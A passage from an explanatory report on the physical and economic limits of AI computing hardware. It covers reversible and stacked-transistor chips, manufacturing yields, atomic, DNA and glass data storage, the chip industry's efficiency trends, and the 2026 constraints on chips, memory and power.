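Neural networks can tolerate some of this, especially if they are trained with similar noise. NeuRRAM, a 2022 research chip with about 3 million memristors, recognised 99.0 per cent of handwritten digits in one standard test and 85.7 per cent of small photographs in a harder one. Its designers reported that this was about as accurate as software with 4-bit weights. These results come from small networks and do not show how accurately a large language model would run on such hardware. Holding the reference model would take more than 300,000 of these chips, even with only one memristor per weight.

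### Vaire's energy-recovering chip

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has built a test chip called Ice River that uses reversible computing to recover some of its energy. The chip's resonator sends energy into simple logic circuits and takes part of it back in each cycle. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compared this to a pendulum and noted that the power supply is on the chip. Most earlier test chips of this kind relied on components outside the chip, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*.

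Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy Vaire's circuit used, the savings are 44 and 29 per cent. That would fit the other published figures, since Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire expected to halve the electricity used by many computations, and TechRadar gave a saving of about 30 per cent in a test in August 2025. The adder is the better guide to savings in computing because the capacitor array does no computation.

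The measurements appear to be Vaire's own. Kahn noted in May 2025 that nobody had independently verified them, and no independent test seems to have appeared since. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) called the device promising but said more demonstrations were needed.

If the adder's saving applied to an entire AI system, the reference training run would use about 100 gigawatt-hours instead of 140. That saving would be useful, but much smaller than the thousandfold gains that supporters of reversible computing hope for. Vaire made the chip with a 22-nanometre process, several generations older than the one used for the B200, so it might well use more energy than a modern conventional chip.

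Hannah Earley, one of Vaire's founders, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple. A second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. Because such circuits save energy by running slowly, *RENESIS* recommends them for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. Matrix multiplication in AI is this kind of work.

### IBM's nanostack

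Of these technologies, the one closest to mass production still uses silicon. In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced "nanostack", which stacks transistors in two layers to fit nearly 100 billion on a fingernail-sized chip. That is almost twice the density of the 2-nanometre chip IBM unveiled in 2021.

A modern logic gate needs two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite voltages. Chip-makers usually put them side by side and are running out of ways to move them closer together. IBM makes them on separate wafers, bonds one wafer on top of the other and staggers the two layers like bricks. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* explains that this also lets engineers choose the best material for each type.

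IBM calls this a 0.7-nanometre technology, but the figure is only a label, like other process-node names. The transistors are arranged in two layers, which gives each one an area about 45 nanometres on a side, compared with about 30 in a single layer. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes the devices as 0.7 nanometres wide and only later explains that the figure does not match the width of the wires.

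The size of the energy saving is unclear. IBM's announcement projects either 50 per cent more performance or 70 per cent greater energy efficiency than its 2-nanometre chip. A chip that is 70 per cent more efficient uses 41 per cent less energy for the same work. IBM Research's explainer projects 70 per cent less energy, which would make the chip more than three times as efficient. The working logic circuit that the announcement mentions is an inverter, which needs only two transistors.

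IBM researchers also estimate that an AI chip made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations a second, six times as many as popular chips today, and cut a three-month training run to a couple of weeks. Doubling the density and increasing the speed by 50 per cent would give only a threefold gain over IBM's 2-nanometre chip. The rest of the sixfold gain presumably arises because today's AI chips are older than the 2-nanometre chip. Faster arithmetic would shorten training that much only if memory and interconnect kept up.

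IBM hopes to start production within five years, by around 2031. Before then, its engineers need to remove heat from the stacked layers, align the wafers precisely, inspect circuits hidden inside the stack and obtain design software that can handle two layers. Huiming Bu of IBM said the team was also still working on thermal noise and on fitting the chips into existing systems (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*).

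### From one device to billions

Making one good transistor is much easier than making 200 billion that all work together. For a B200-sized chip to have an even chance of containing no faulty transistors, each transistor's chance of failing must be at most one in 290 billion. The failure rate for RV32-WUJI's transistors was one in 1,250, about 230 million times that limit. Hills and colleagues did better with nanotubes, and in one test all 57,600 transistors in 14,400 gates worked. But that test was too small to rule out a failure rate of one in 20,000.

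Commercial chips can work despite some faults, because manufacturers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty sections. This works only if faults are rare. At RV32-WUJI's failure rate, a multiplier with 4,000 transistors would contain three faulty ones on average, so hardly any sections would be free of faults.

Working transistors vary in the voltage at which they switch, and the more transistors a chip has, the further its worst ones will be from the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, the worst of 100 transistors will be about 2.6 standard deviations from the average, and the worst of 200 billion about 7. With a standard deviation of 30 millivolts, the worst of 200 billion would be off by about 210 millivolts, a large part of the roughly 500 that a transistor needs to switch reliably. A design that works for a hundred transistors in a laboratory may therefore fail in a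 full-sized chip.

Contact resistance is a particular problem for very small transistors. Current passes from a metal wire into the semiconductor and out again, and each crossing adds resistance that does not fall when the transistor gets shorter. In Peña and colleagues' tungsten disulfide ribbons, a contact to a ribbon 50 nanometres wide had a resistance of about 13,500 ohms. The whole transistor had a resistance of about 48,000 ohms (it passed 21 microamps at one volt), so its two contacts accounted for roughly half of the total. Contacts also varied from chip to chip. One molybdenum disulfide ribbon carried twice as much current for its width as a shorter one on another chip, and the researchers attributed the difference to contact resistance.

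Some groups have begun to work on these problems at larger scales. In *Scaling of Two-Dimensional Semiconductor Nanoribbons for High-Performance Electronics*, Lan (2026) studied ribbon transistors of both types. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the work included measuring variation across whole arrays with contacts 60 nanometres apart. WhatPSU's *Breakthrough in 2D Material Transistor Integration at 300 mm Scale* reports that the Belgian research centre imec, with the chip-maker TSMC and the equipment-maker ASML, has put transistors made from similar materials on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced chip plants use.

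Every extra manufacturing step is a chance to ruin the chip, and RV16X-NANO took more than 100 steps to make. If each of 100 steps left 99.9 per cent of chips intact, 90 per cent would survive the whole process, but at 99 per cent per step, only 37 per cent would. This is one reason IBM wants a new lithography machine that can print wires 16 nanometres apart in a single step instead of several.

The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. Suppose a finished wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large chips. If 80 per cent of them work, each costs about $420. If only 1 per cent work, each costs about $33,000 and would have to do 80 times as much computing to be as good value.

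## Atomic, DNA and other dense storage built in laboratories

Memory is easier to build from single atoms than a processor is, because a stored bit only has to keep its state until it is read or changed. Laboratories have therefore come much closer to the atomic scale in storage than in processing. Their results are best known for density, the amount of data stored per unit of space, but read speed, write speed, how long the data last and the cost of storage matter as much.

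An archive can be slow if it is cheap and lasts for decades. A running model's weights need fast memory, as explained earlier, but that memory has to hold them only while the machine is on. A medium that is excellent for one of these jobs may therefore be useless for the other.

### A kilobyte written in single atoms

Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, stored 1,016 bytes by moving atoms on a piece of copper. They covered the copper with a single layer of chlorine atoms, which settle into a square grid, and left about one site in nine empty. Each bit is a chlorine atom and a gap next to each other, and it is 0 if the gap comes first and 1 if the atom does.

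To change a bit, the researchers brought the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope close to the atom and passed a current of about a microamp, which made the atom hop into the gap. With a good tip, more than 99 per cent of hops went in the intended direction. Software found the gaps in each image, planned their routes and moved them without human help.

Each bit needs a border of chlorine atoms to separate its gap from the next one, so it takes up six sites on the grid. Some areas had defects, and the software marked 17 of the 144 blocks as broken and skipped them. Even with the broken blocks included, the memory held 0.778 bits per square nanometre, about 1,000 times the density of the best hard drives of the time. At that density, the reference model's weights would fit in a square about 3 millimetres wide. The texts Kalff and colleagues stored included a passage from Feynman's 1959 talk,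 in which he had allowed 100 atoms per bit.

The memory was extremely slow. The microscope took about a minute to read a 64-bit block and two minutes to rewrite it, so reading the whole kilobyte would take about two hours. Kalff and colleagues thought faster electronics could read a million bits a second, but they did not demonstrate this.

The memory also had to stay cold. The researchers wrote it at 1.5 kelvin and found that gaps stayed in place for at least 44 hours at 77.5 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They calculated that an atom needs only 0.3 electronvolts to hop into a gap and makes about 5 × 10^13 attempts a second. The fraction of attempts that succeed is e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy needed, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 400 million attempts would succeed each second, and the data would be lost at once.

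In *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)*, Achal, Rashidi and colleagues (2019) stored bits by removing single hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-coated silicon. Although they worked at 4.5 kelvin, the data should survive at room temperature, because earlier experiments suggest that the gaps left by the atoms stay in place well above it. Their memory held 1.36 bits per square nanometre, nearly twice the density of the chlorine memory, but it had only 24 bits.

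Their main advance was a simpler way to erase. Previously, the tip had to carry hydrogen atoms to the gaps and leave to collect more when it ran out. In the new method, the tip removes a second hydrogen atom beside the gap. The pair of gaps then captures a hydrogen molecule from the surrounding gas, which fills both, and the tip can be used elsewhere. In a test on three sites, the first took 30 minutes to fill because the gas pressure had to build up. The other two then filled within a minute of each other.

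Other groups have tried different kinds of atomic bit. In *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface* (2002), Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues tested single silicon atoms as bits for use at room temperature, and described reading them by microscope as "obvious, albeit slow". *Force-Based Reading and Writing of Individual Single-Atom Magnets* (2025) reports reading and writing the magnetism of single holmium atoms. Its experiment used force instead of current, which should produce less heat.

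All these memories depend on a microscope tip that works on one spot at a time. According to *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), the basic design of these microscopes has barely changed since 1982, and turning them into manufacturing tools would take "dramatic re-engineering", including faster writing and many tips working in parallel. A practical atomic memory would need the same improvements.

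### How DNA storage works

DNA stores information in a chain of four chemical units, or bases, known as A, C, G and T. Storing a file in it takes five steps:

1. Encoding: software translates the file's bits into bases, at up to two bits per base, and divides them among many short strands. It gives each strand an index, which records its place in the file, and a primer, a short sequence that works as a label. It also adds spare data for correcting errors.
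2. Synthesis: a machine builds the strands one base at a time. Each new base carries a chemical cap that stops a second one from joining, and the machine removes the cap before it adds the next base.
3. Storage: the operator dries the DNA and seals it away from water, oxygen and ultraviolet light. Water does the most damage.
4. Sequencing: to retrieve one file, the operator uses its primer to make many copies of the strands that carry it. A sequencing machine then reads their bases.
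5. Error correction: software puts the strands in order, compares several readings of each and uses the spare data to repair mistakes and replace lost strands.

Synthetic DNA strands are short because errors build up during synthesis. The *DNA Data Storage Technology Review* (2025), published by the storage industry trade association SNIA, reports that each cycle of chemical synthesis succeeds a little more than 99.5 per cent of the time. At exactly 99.5 per cent, only about 22 per cent of 300-base strands would be free of errors. A typical strand therefore has fewer than 300 bases and holds only tens of bytes.

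DNA storage works on a small scale. *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Organick and colleagues stored 35 files, more than 200 megabytes in all, in 13 million DNA strands. They retrieved every file separately and without errors after reading each strand about five times. A different coding scheme, DNA Fountain, stored about 1.57 bits per base, close to the maximum of two.

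Estimates of how much a gram of DNA can hold vary widely. Luo and colleagues give a theoretical capacity of 455 exabytes (4.55 × 10^20 bytes), which corresponds to two bits per base with only one copy of each strand. A real archive needs many copies. *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* gives a lower theoretical capacity of 215 petabytes (2.15 × 10^17 bytes). Even at that density, the reference model's weights would fit in about five micrograms of DNA.

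### What writing in DNA costs

*An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems* (El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis, 2026) estimates, from curves fitted to past prices, that writing a megabyte in DNA cost $19,588 in 2025 and reading it cost 22 cents. At those prices, writing the reference model's weights in DNA would cost almost $20 billion, compared with about six dollars on tape, and reading them once from DNA would cost about $220,000.

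The cost analysis in *DNA diamond formulates a decomposable composite letter constellation model* uses a lower price of five cents per 100 bases. At two bits per base, writing the weights would cost $2 billion. The paper's method encodes data in mixtures of bases instead of single ones, which reduced synthesis costs by 47 to 57 per cent compared with ordinary four-base storage. Even with that reduction, writing data to DNA would cost more than 100 million times as much as writing it to tape.

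El-Shaikh and colleagues calculated that if past trends continued, a DNA archive would match a commercial tape archive in total cost in 2332. Nobody can forecast prices that far ahead, and the researchers offered the date only as a scenario, but it shows how large the cost gap is. A starting price ten times lower would bring the date forward by only about 40 years, because tape is getting cheaper too. If DNA synthesis prices fell as fast as sequencing prices have, the cost of writing data to DNA would match tape's by 2090.

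Writing data to DNA is also slow. SNIA puts the typical speed at about 100 megabytes a day, compared with 400 megabytes a second for tape. Making more strands at once would help. In 2022 Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, said it had a chip with about 100 million synthesis sites that could write a gigabyte per run. An American government roadmap had projected chips with nearly 100 billion sites by 2027.

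Finding one file among many is also difficult. Only a limited number of primers work well together in the same pool of DNA, so files in a large pool have to share them. If 1,000 files of equal size were split evenly among ten primers, retrieving one file would require copying and sequencing the strands of 100 files. El-Shaikh and colleagues suggest keeping the DNA in separate containers, which takes up more room and needs more handling.

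Companies have begun to offer DNA storage anyway. Atlas Data Storage claims that its Eon 100 service holds 60 petabytes in 60 cubic inches, or about a litre, but Tom's Hardware could not find a price. Thomas Heinis, one of the researchers behind the cost analysis, told Live Science that the device was hard to assess without performance data, and that Catalog, which had made similar promises, had recently gone out of business.

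### Storage in glass

Glass storage is less dense than atomic memory or DNA, but it is much closer to practical use. In Microsoft's Project Silica, a laser fires extremely short pulses into a sheet of glass two millimetres thick. Each pulse changes the glass at one small point, called a voxel, and the voxels form hundreds of layers. A microscope photographs the layers, and machine-learning software decodes the data from the images.

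Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, reports that a piece of fused silica, a pure and expensive glass, holds 4.8 terabytes. Borosilicate, the glass in ovenware, holds 2 terabytes but costs less per terabyte. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*, reading borosilicate also requires one camera instead of three or four. Accelerated ageing tests suggest the data would last more than 10,000 years.

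ScienceAlert reports a write speed of about 65.9 megabits, or 8 megabytes, a second. That is about 36 times the 230 kilobytes a second that Optica, a scientific publisher, reported for a University of Southampton method in 2021. More laser beams could increase the write speed further. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black said the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

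### One terabyte in each medium

The table shows how long one device would take to write and read the reference model's weights. The estimates assume that flash memory and tape read as fast as they write. The glass reading time uses 45 megabytes a second, which Black gives as a required speed, not a measured one. The DNA estimates assume one bit per base, five readings of each strand and a sequencing machine that reads 8 trillion bases a day. The last row uses the 10 terabytes a second assumed earlier for an AI chip's memory.

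| Medium | Time to write 1 TB | Time to read 1 TB | How long the data last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine atoms | 475,000 years | 240,000 years | at least 44 hours at 77.5 K |
| DNA | 27 years | about 5 days | decades to centuries |
| Glass | 34 hours | 6 hours | over 10,000 years (estimate) |
| Tape | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | up to 30 years |
| Flash memory | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | years |
| Fast memory beside an AI chip | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | while the power is on |

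Running many devices in parallel would shorten all these times. But matching the fast memory would take 80 million microscope tips, even if each reached the million bits a second that Kalff and colleagues hoped for. It would take about 220,000 glass readers or 10,000 flash drives.

### Archives, training data and weights in use

Training text is much easier to supply than weights. The reference training run uses about 330 terabytes of text, so a 58-day run would need only 66 megabytes a second. A single tape drive or two glass readers could keep up if the text was already in the right order. The text would fill 69 pieces of fused silica, which one laser system would need about 15 months to write. Writing it to tape would cost about $2,100, so price hardly limits how much text a developer can keep.

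DNA is a poor choice for storing training data. At five cents per 100 bases, writing 330 terabytes would cost $660 billion. DNA makes more sense for small, valuable records that people want to keep for centuries and rarely read. El-Shaikh and colleagues suggest using it for government archives and records needed to recover from a global disaster.

None of the laboratory media could hold a model's weights while it runs. A single glass reader would take six hours to supply the weights for one token. Glass is even less suitable for the model's working notes, because the machine adds to them with every token and glass cannot be rewritten. Glass or tape could still hold a spare copy of the model, which an operator would load into fast memory before running it.

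The experiments largely support what advocates of molecular storage claim about density. Kalff and colleagues suggested stacking their memory in layers five nanometres apart. At the density they achieved, a cubic centimetre would hold about 2 × 10^19 bytes, a fifth of what Merkle predicted for a memory the size of a sugar cube. Nobody has built such a stack, but a single layer shows that a few atoms can store a bit that a machine can read and change.

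Laboratory storage has improved less in speed and cost than in density. Atomic memories still hold a kilobyte or less, and the cost of writing DNA has been falling only slightly faster than the cost of tape. Glass storage has improved more quickly, but it competes with tape. None of this work would yet relieve the shortage of fast memory, the storage that limits a running model.

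## What the chip industry's record shows

AI still runs on silicon chips, which have improved for decades without atomic memories or nanotube processors. The industry's progress is good evidence of how fast computing improves in practice, and of how demand changes when computing gets cheaper.

### How fast computing has improved

*How far can we push computing?*, published by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026, surveyed the chip industry's long-running trends. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), it found that most of them had slowed or ended, and noted that they are observations about what engineers have achieved, not laws of physics.

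Moore's law is the industry's best-known trend. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and it did so for decades. Using a new database of processors up to 2025, Koomey found in *What's next for computing?* (2026) that the trend is "definitely slowing". Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that doubling was taking closer to three years, according to *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Money.bg. Over ten years, that slowdown would reduce the gain from 32-fold to about tenfold.

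Dennard scaling is the reason smaller transistors once made chips faster without making them hotter. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage halve, its capacitance C also halves, and the energy it loses per switch, which is proportional to CV², falls to an eighth. The transistor can also switch twice as often, and at that rate it uses a quarter of the power it did before. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so each square centimetre gives off as much heat as before.

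This stopped working around 2005, because transistors designed for much lower voltages leak too much current. If the voltage stays the same, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per switch. Four times as many transistors then give off twice as much heat, even at the same clock speed. Clock speeds levelled off in 2005, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020). Farsight's *Are we at the end of Moore's law* reports that the performance of a single processor core grew by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2001, but by only 3.5 per cent a year by 2018. Over fifteen years, performance would grow more than 500-fold at the earlier rate but would not even double at the later one. Chip-makers have since relied on many cores working in parallel, which suits AI's matrix multiplications but not work that must happen in sequence.

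Koomey's law describes the growth in computing per joule of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites doubling times of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. AI chips have improved faster than the post-2000 rate. At the rate given in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), their efficiency doubles about every two years.

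Some of the progress in AI chips came from using less precise numbers. *Machine Learning Trends*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits increased speed tenfold. Designers have since moved to 8 and even 4 bits, so they have few such steps left.

Kryder's law is the hard-disk equivalent of Moore's law. IBM's first disk drive, from the 1950s, recorded about 2,000 bits per square inch, and today's drives record well over a trillion, according to Science and Culture's *How Small Became Beautiful* (2026). That is about 29 doublings in 70 years, or one every 2.4 years. However, MIT Technology Review found that progress had become very slow. The size of atoms is not yet the limit, since the chlorine memory described earlier held about 500 trillion bits per square inch.

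The price of AI computing has fallen quickly. Epoch AI calculated that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49 per cent a year. These figures use the chips' peak speeds, which they seldom reach in real work.

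| Measure | Recent doubling time | Gain over ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 3 years | 10 times |
| Computing per joule, processors in general | 2.7 years | 13 times |
| Computing per joule, leading AI chips | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 1.7 years | 54 times |
| Arithmetic speed, AI chips | 2.3 years | 20 times |
| Memory bandwidth, AI chips | 4 years | 6 times |

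At 49 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain in performance per dollar takes about 17 years and a trillionfold gain almost 70.

### What a 2-nanometre process measures

The Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre process, called N2, in late 2025, though no important feature of the process is two nanometres wide. Engineers measure a process by its gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and its metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires. For 2-nanometre chips, the gate pitch is about 45 to 50 nanometres and the metal pitch about 20 to 32, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Основа наших технологий*. Ho and colleagues give a gate pitch of 48 nanometres for the 3-nanometre generation, so the gate pitch hardly changed while the number in the name fell by a third.

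The same Ukrainian article puts N2's density at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's rival process and 231 million for Samsung's. Each transistor in N2 therefore takes up about 3,200 square nanometres, 800 times the area of a square two nanometres wide. Whole chips are less dense. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 10,000 square nanometres per transistor.

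Read literally, chip labels such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" make silicon look closer to its physical limit than it is. According to the 2020 Simons Foundation article, features smaller than five nanometres would probably be impossible because electrons would leak through such narrow gaps. Chips with these labels have since gone on sale, but they do not disprove this, because their gates are still tens of nanometres apart.

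According to Money.bg, N2 runs 10 to 15 per cent faster than the previous generation at the same power, or uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. The two generations are about three years apart, so the manufacturing process improved efficiency by only 10 to 13 per cent a year. The rest of the 40 per cent annual efficiency gain in AI chips must come mainly from better designs and from calculating with less precise numbers.

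In its 2022 roadmap, the chip industry expected the gate pitch to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, according to Ho and colleagues. Chip-makers are therefore turning to stacked transistors, as in IBM's nanostack, to fit more of them into the same area.

### Why memory bandwidth has grown more slowly

At the rates in Epoch's *Machine Learning Trends*, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about sixfold. If processors balanced the two at the start, by the end they could do more than three times as much arithmetic as their memory could supply data for.

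Smaller transistors speed up arithmetic because more multipliers fit on a chip. But most of an AI system's memory is on separate chips, and the connections to it are much larger than transistors and harder to shrink. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of wires within a chip has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since 2007, so smaller transistors have not reduced the energy needed to send a bit a given distance.

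By their figures, reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, and a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. The H100 is designed to use 700 watts. If all of that power were used to read memory, it could read at most 17.5 terabytes a second, enough for about 17 passes a second through the reference model's weights.

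Nvidia's H200 shows how much a chip can gain from better memory. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm, the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it can generate up to 1.9 times as much text with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of that gain may come from the larger memory, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

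Another solution is to keep memory and arithmetic on one very large piece of silicon. Lithography machines can normally print a chip of only about 800 square millimetres. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor with four trillion transistors from a whole wafer. Jacobs reports in *The microchip era may be ending* that it has 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of leading conventional chips. Shivam points out in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing* that such processors are expensive and hard to make. Other companies stack finished chips, but the links between layers are much sparser than the wiring within each layer.

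Efforts like these may have begun to narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which do long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

### How much efficiency silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. They split the energy of one operation into what the transistors lose and what the wires lose:

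E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges a wire of average length L, with capacitance C per metre, to a voltage V.

They gave each quantity a range of plausible limits. For example, the smallest reliable switch might lose from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, and a 4-bit operation might need 30 to 3,000 switches. The average wire might be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long and work at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time.

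Ho and colleagues' typical estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry, roughly in proportion to the square of their length, so this equals about 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule at its peak. They concluded that there was an even chance that efficiency would stop improving before it reached 207 times the H100's level.

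One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The pessimistic end of their estimate for wires, converted to 16-bit operations, is roughly what the H100 already achieves. Their central figure may also be too optimistic, because they counted the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not the long ones to memory. Cannell, who gave more weight to wires, expected less than a tenfold gain.

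The B200 has already achieved part of the 207-fold gain. Its peak of 4 × 10^12 operations per joule, given earlier, leaves a further gain of about 70-fold, or about 140-fold if that peak includes skipped multiplications by zero, as Nvidia's headline figures often do. Starting from the H100, efficiency would reach the central limit in about 16 years if it grew by 40 per cent a year, or 21 years if it doubled every 2.7 years.

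At the central limit, the arithmetic for the reference training run would use about 480 megawatt-hours with 16-bit numbers, compared with the 140 gigawatt-hours estimated earlier for 2026 hardware. With 4-bit numbers it would use about 30 megawatt-hours, but these might be too imprecise to train the same model.

Ho and colleagues excluded reversible computing, optical links, carbon nanotubes and computing inside memory from their estimate. Any gain much beyond a few hundredfold would probably need one of these, or a more radical change such as molecular machinery. According to MIT Technology Review, today's chips use less than a million times the energy of the Landauer limit, so even a perfect computer that erases bits could not be a trillion times more energy-efficient.

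### Past promises

Hewlett-Packard, where Philip Kuekes worked on the molecular computer mentioned earlier, hoped in 1999 to fit many Pentium processors on a grain of sand. Molecular electronics has not achieved this, but silicon has reached the density the company wanted. The original Pentium had 3.1 million transistors. At N2's density, a square half a millimetre wide, about the size of a grain of sand, would hold 78 million, enough for 25 Pentiums. Such a chip would still need external memory and power.

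The industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, also included projections of molecular and mechanical devices for 2016. In 2016, commercial processors used neither. Chip-makers had instead reshaped the silicon transistor into a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides, which reduced leakage. In TSMC's N2 process, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all four sides.

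The chip industry's roadmap was too optimistic even about ordinary chips. Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, said it had been too optimistic for a decade, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*. New manufacturing methods came years late or not at all. The roadmap ended about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard to maintain, according to the computer scientist John Hennessy's slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026).

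Pessimists have made mistakes too. The Economist article quoted the analyst Linley Gwennap as saying that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint", citing Intel's slow growth up to 2015. Gwennap was right that progress would get harder but wrong that it would stop paying for itself, because AI chips have since become dozens of times cheaper for the same performance.

Energy use has come much closer to the roadmap's projections than the new devices did. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the engineer said the roadmap ended at about 50,000 kT per operation, including typical wires. Reilly and Lloyd's figure for a modern transistor, 10^-16 joules, is about 24,000 kT without wires. The figures are not exactly comparable, but chips appear to have come close to the roadmap's end point without going far beyond it.

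### What limits AI systems in 2026

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and almost all of the chips come from one company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. At peak speed it could finish the reference training run in about four days. But the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year. After two more years of growth at that rate, a training run would be 25 times as large as the reference run and would take Colossus 2 more than three months, even at peak speed.

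At this rate of growth, better chips ease the limit on electric power less than any other limit. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 per cent, each year's new chips need about 80 per cent more electricity than the previous year's. MIT Technology Review found that the largest operators were adding capacity faster than the grid could supply power. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

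According to a Stanford University course page based on Epoch's estimates, energy is the tightest constraint, with capacity growing 15 per cent a year, compared with 28 per cent for memory bandwidth and 45 per cent for chip production. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it ignores efficiency. With 40 per cent more computing per joule, a 15 per cent larger power supply would support about 61 per cent more computing, though that is still much less than the growth in chip sales.

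The amount of fast memory in a machine limits which models it can run. Wing estimates that a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, including working space. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, so an operator has to use more machines or less precise weights. Eight H200s can hold the whole model. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists new memory and optical links among the technologies being advanced by demand from AI.

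Capital may become the limit if the other shortages ease. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter earnings. Three more years of growth at that rate would take their annual spending to about $4 trillion. The companies would need either very large revenues or investors willing to wait for them.

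### Whether cheaper computing ends scarcity

AI of a given ability gets cheaper much faster than chips do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls five- to tenfold a year. The rate varies greatly by test. The paper also cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for a harder set. Since chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.5-fold a year, most of the fall must come from better software, smaller models and competition.

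Total spending on AI chips has nevertheless risen. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose about 2.4-fold over those two years, so buyers got about 12 times as much computing for five times the money. If energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, the chips bought in 2025 would need about six times as much electricity as those bought in 2023.

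Economists call this kind of response the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Cheaper computing makes more uses worthwhile. If the price halves and people use more than twice as much, total spending goes up.

The AI figures are only weak evidence of a rebound. Spending on chips also grew because ChatGPT showed investors and customers what language models could do, and because companies were competing to build better ones. Some of that growth would probably have happened even if prices had stayed constant. Developers keep moving to more demanding uses. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That growth could not last long whatever computing cost, since doubling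 every month for a year is a 4,096-fold increase.

Computing can become cheaper while the newest AI abilities remain scarce, because people want different things from AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that if demand outran supply, access to the best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would switch to smaller, cheaper models that would soon match today's best.

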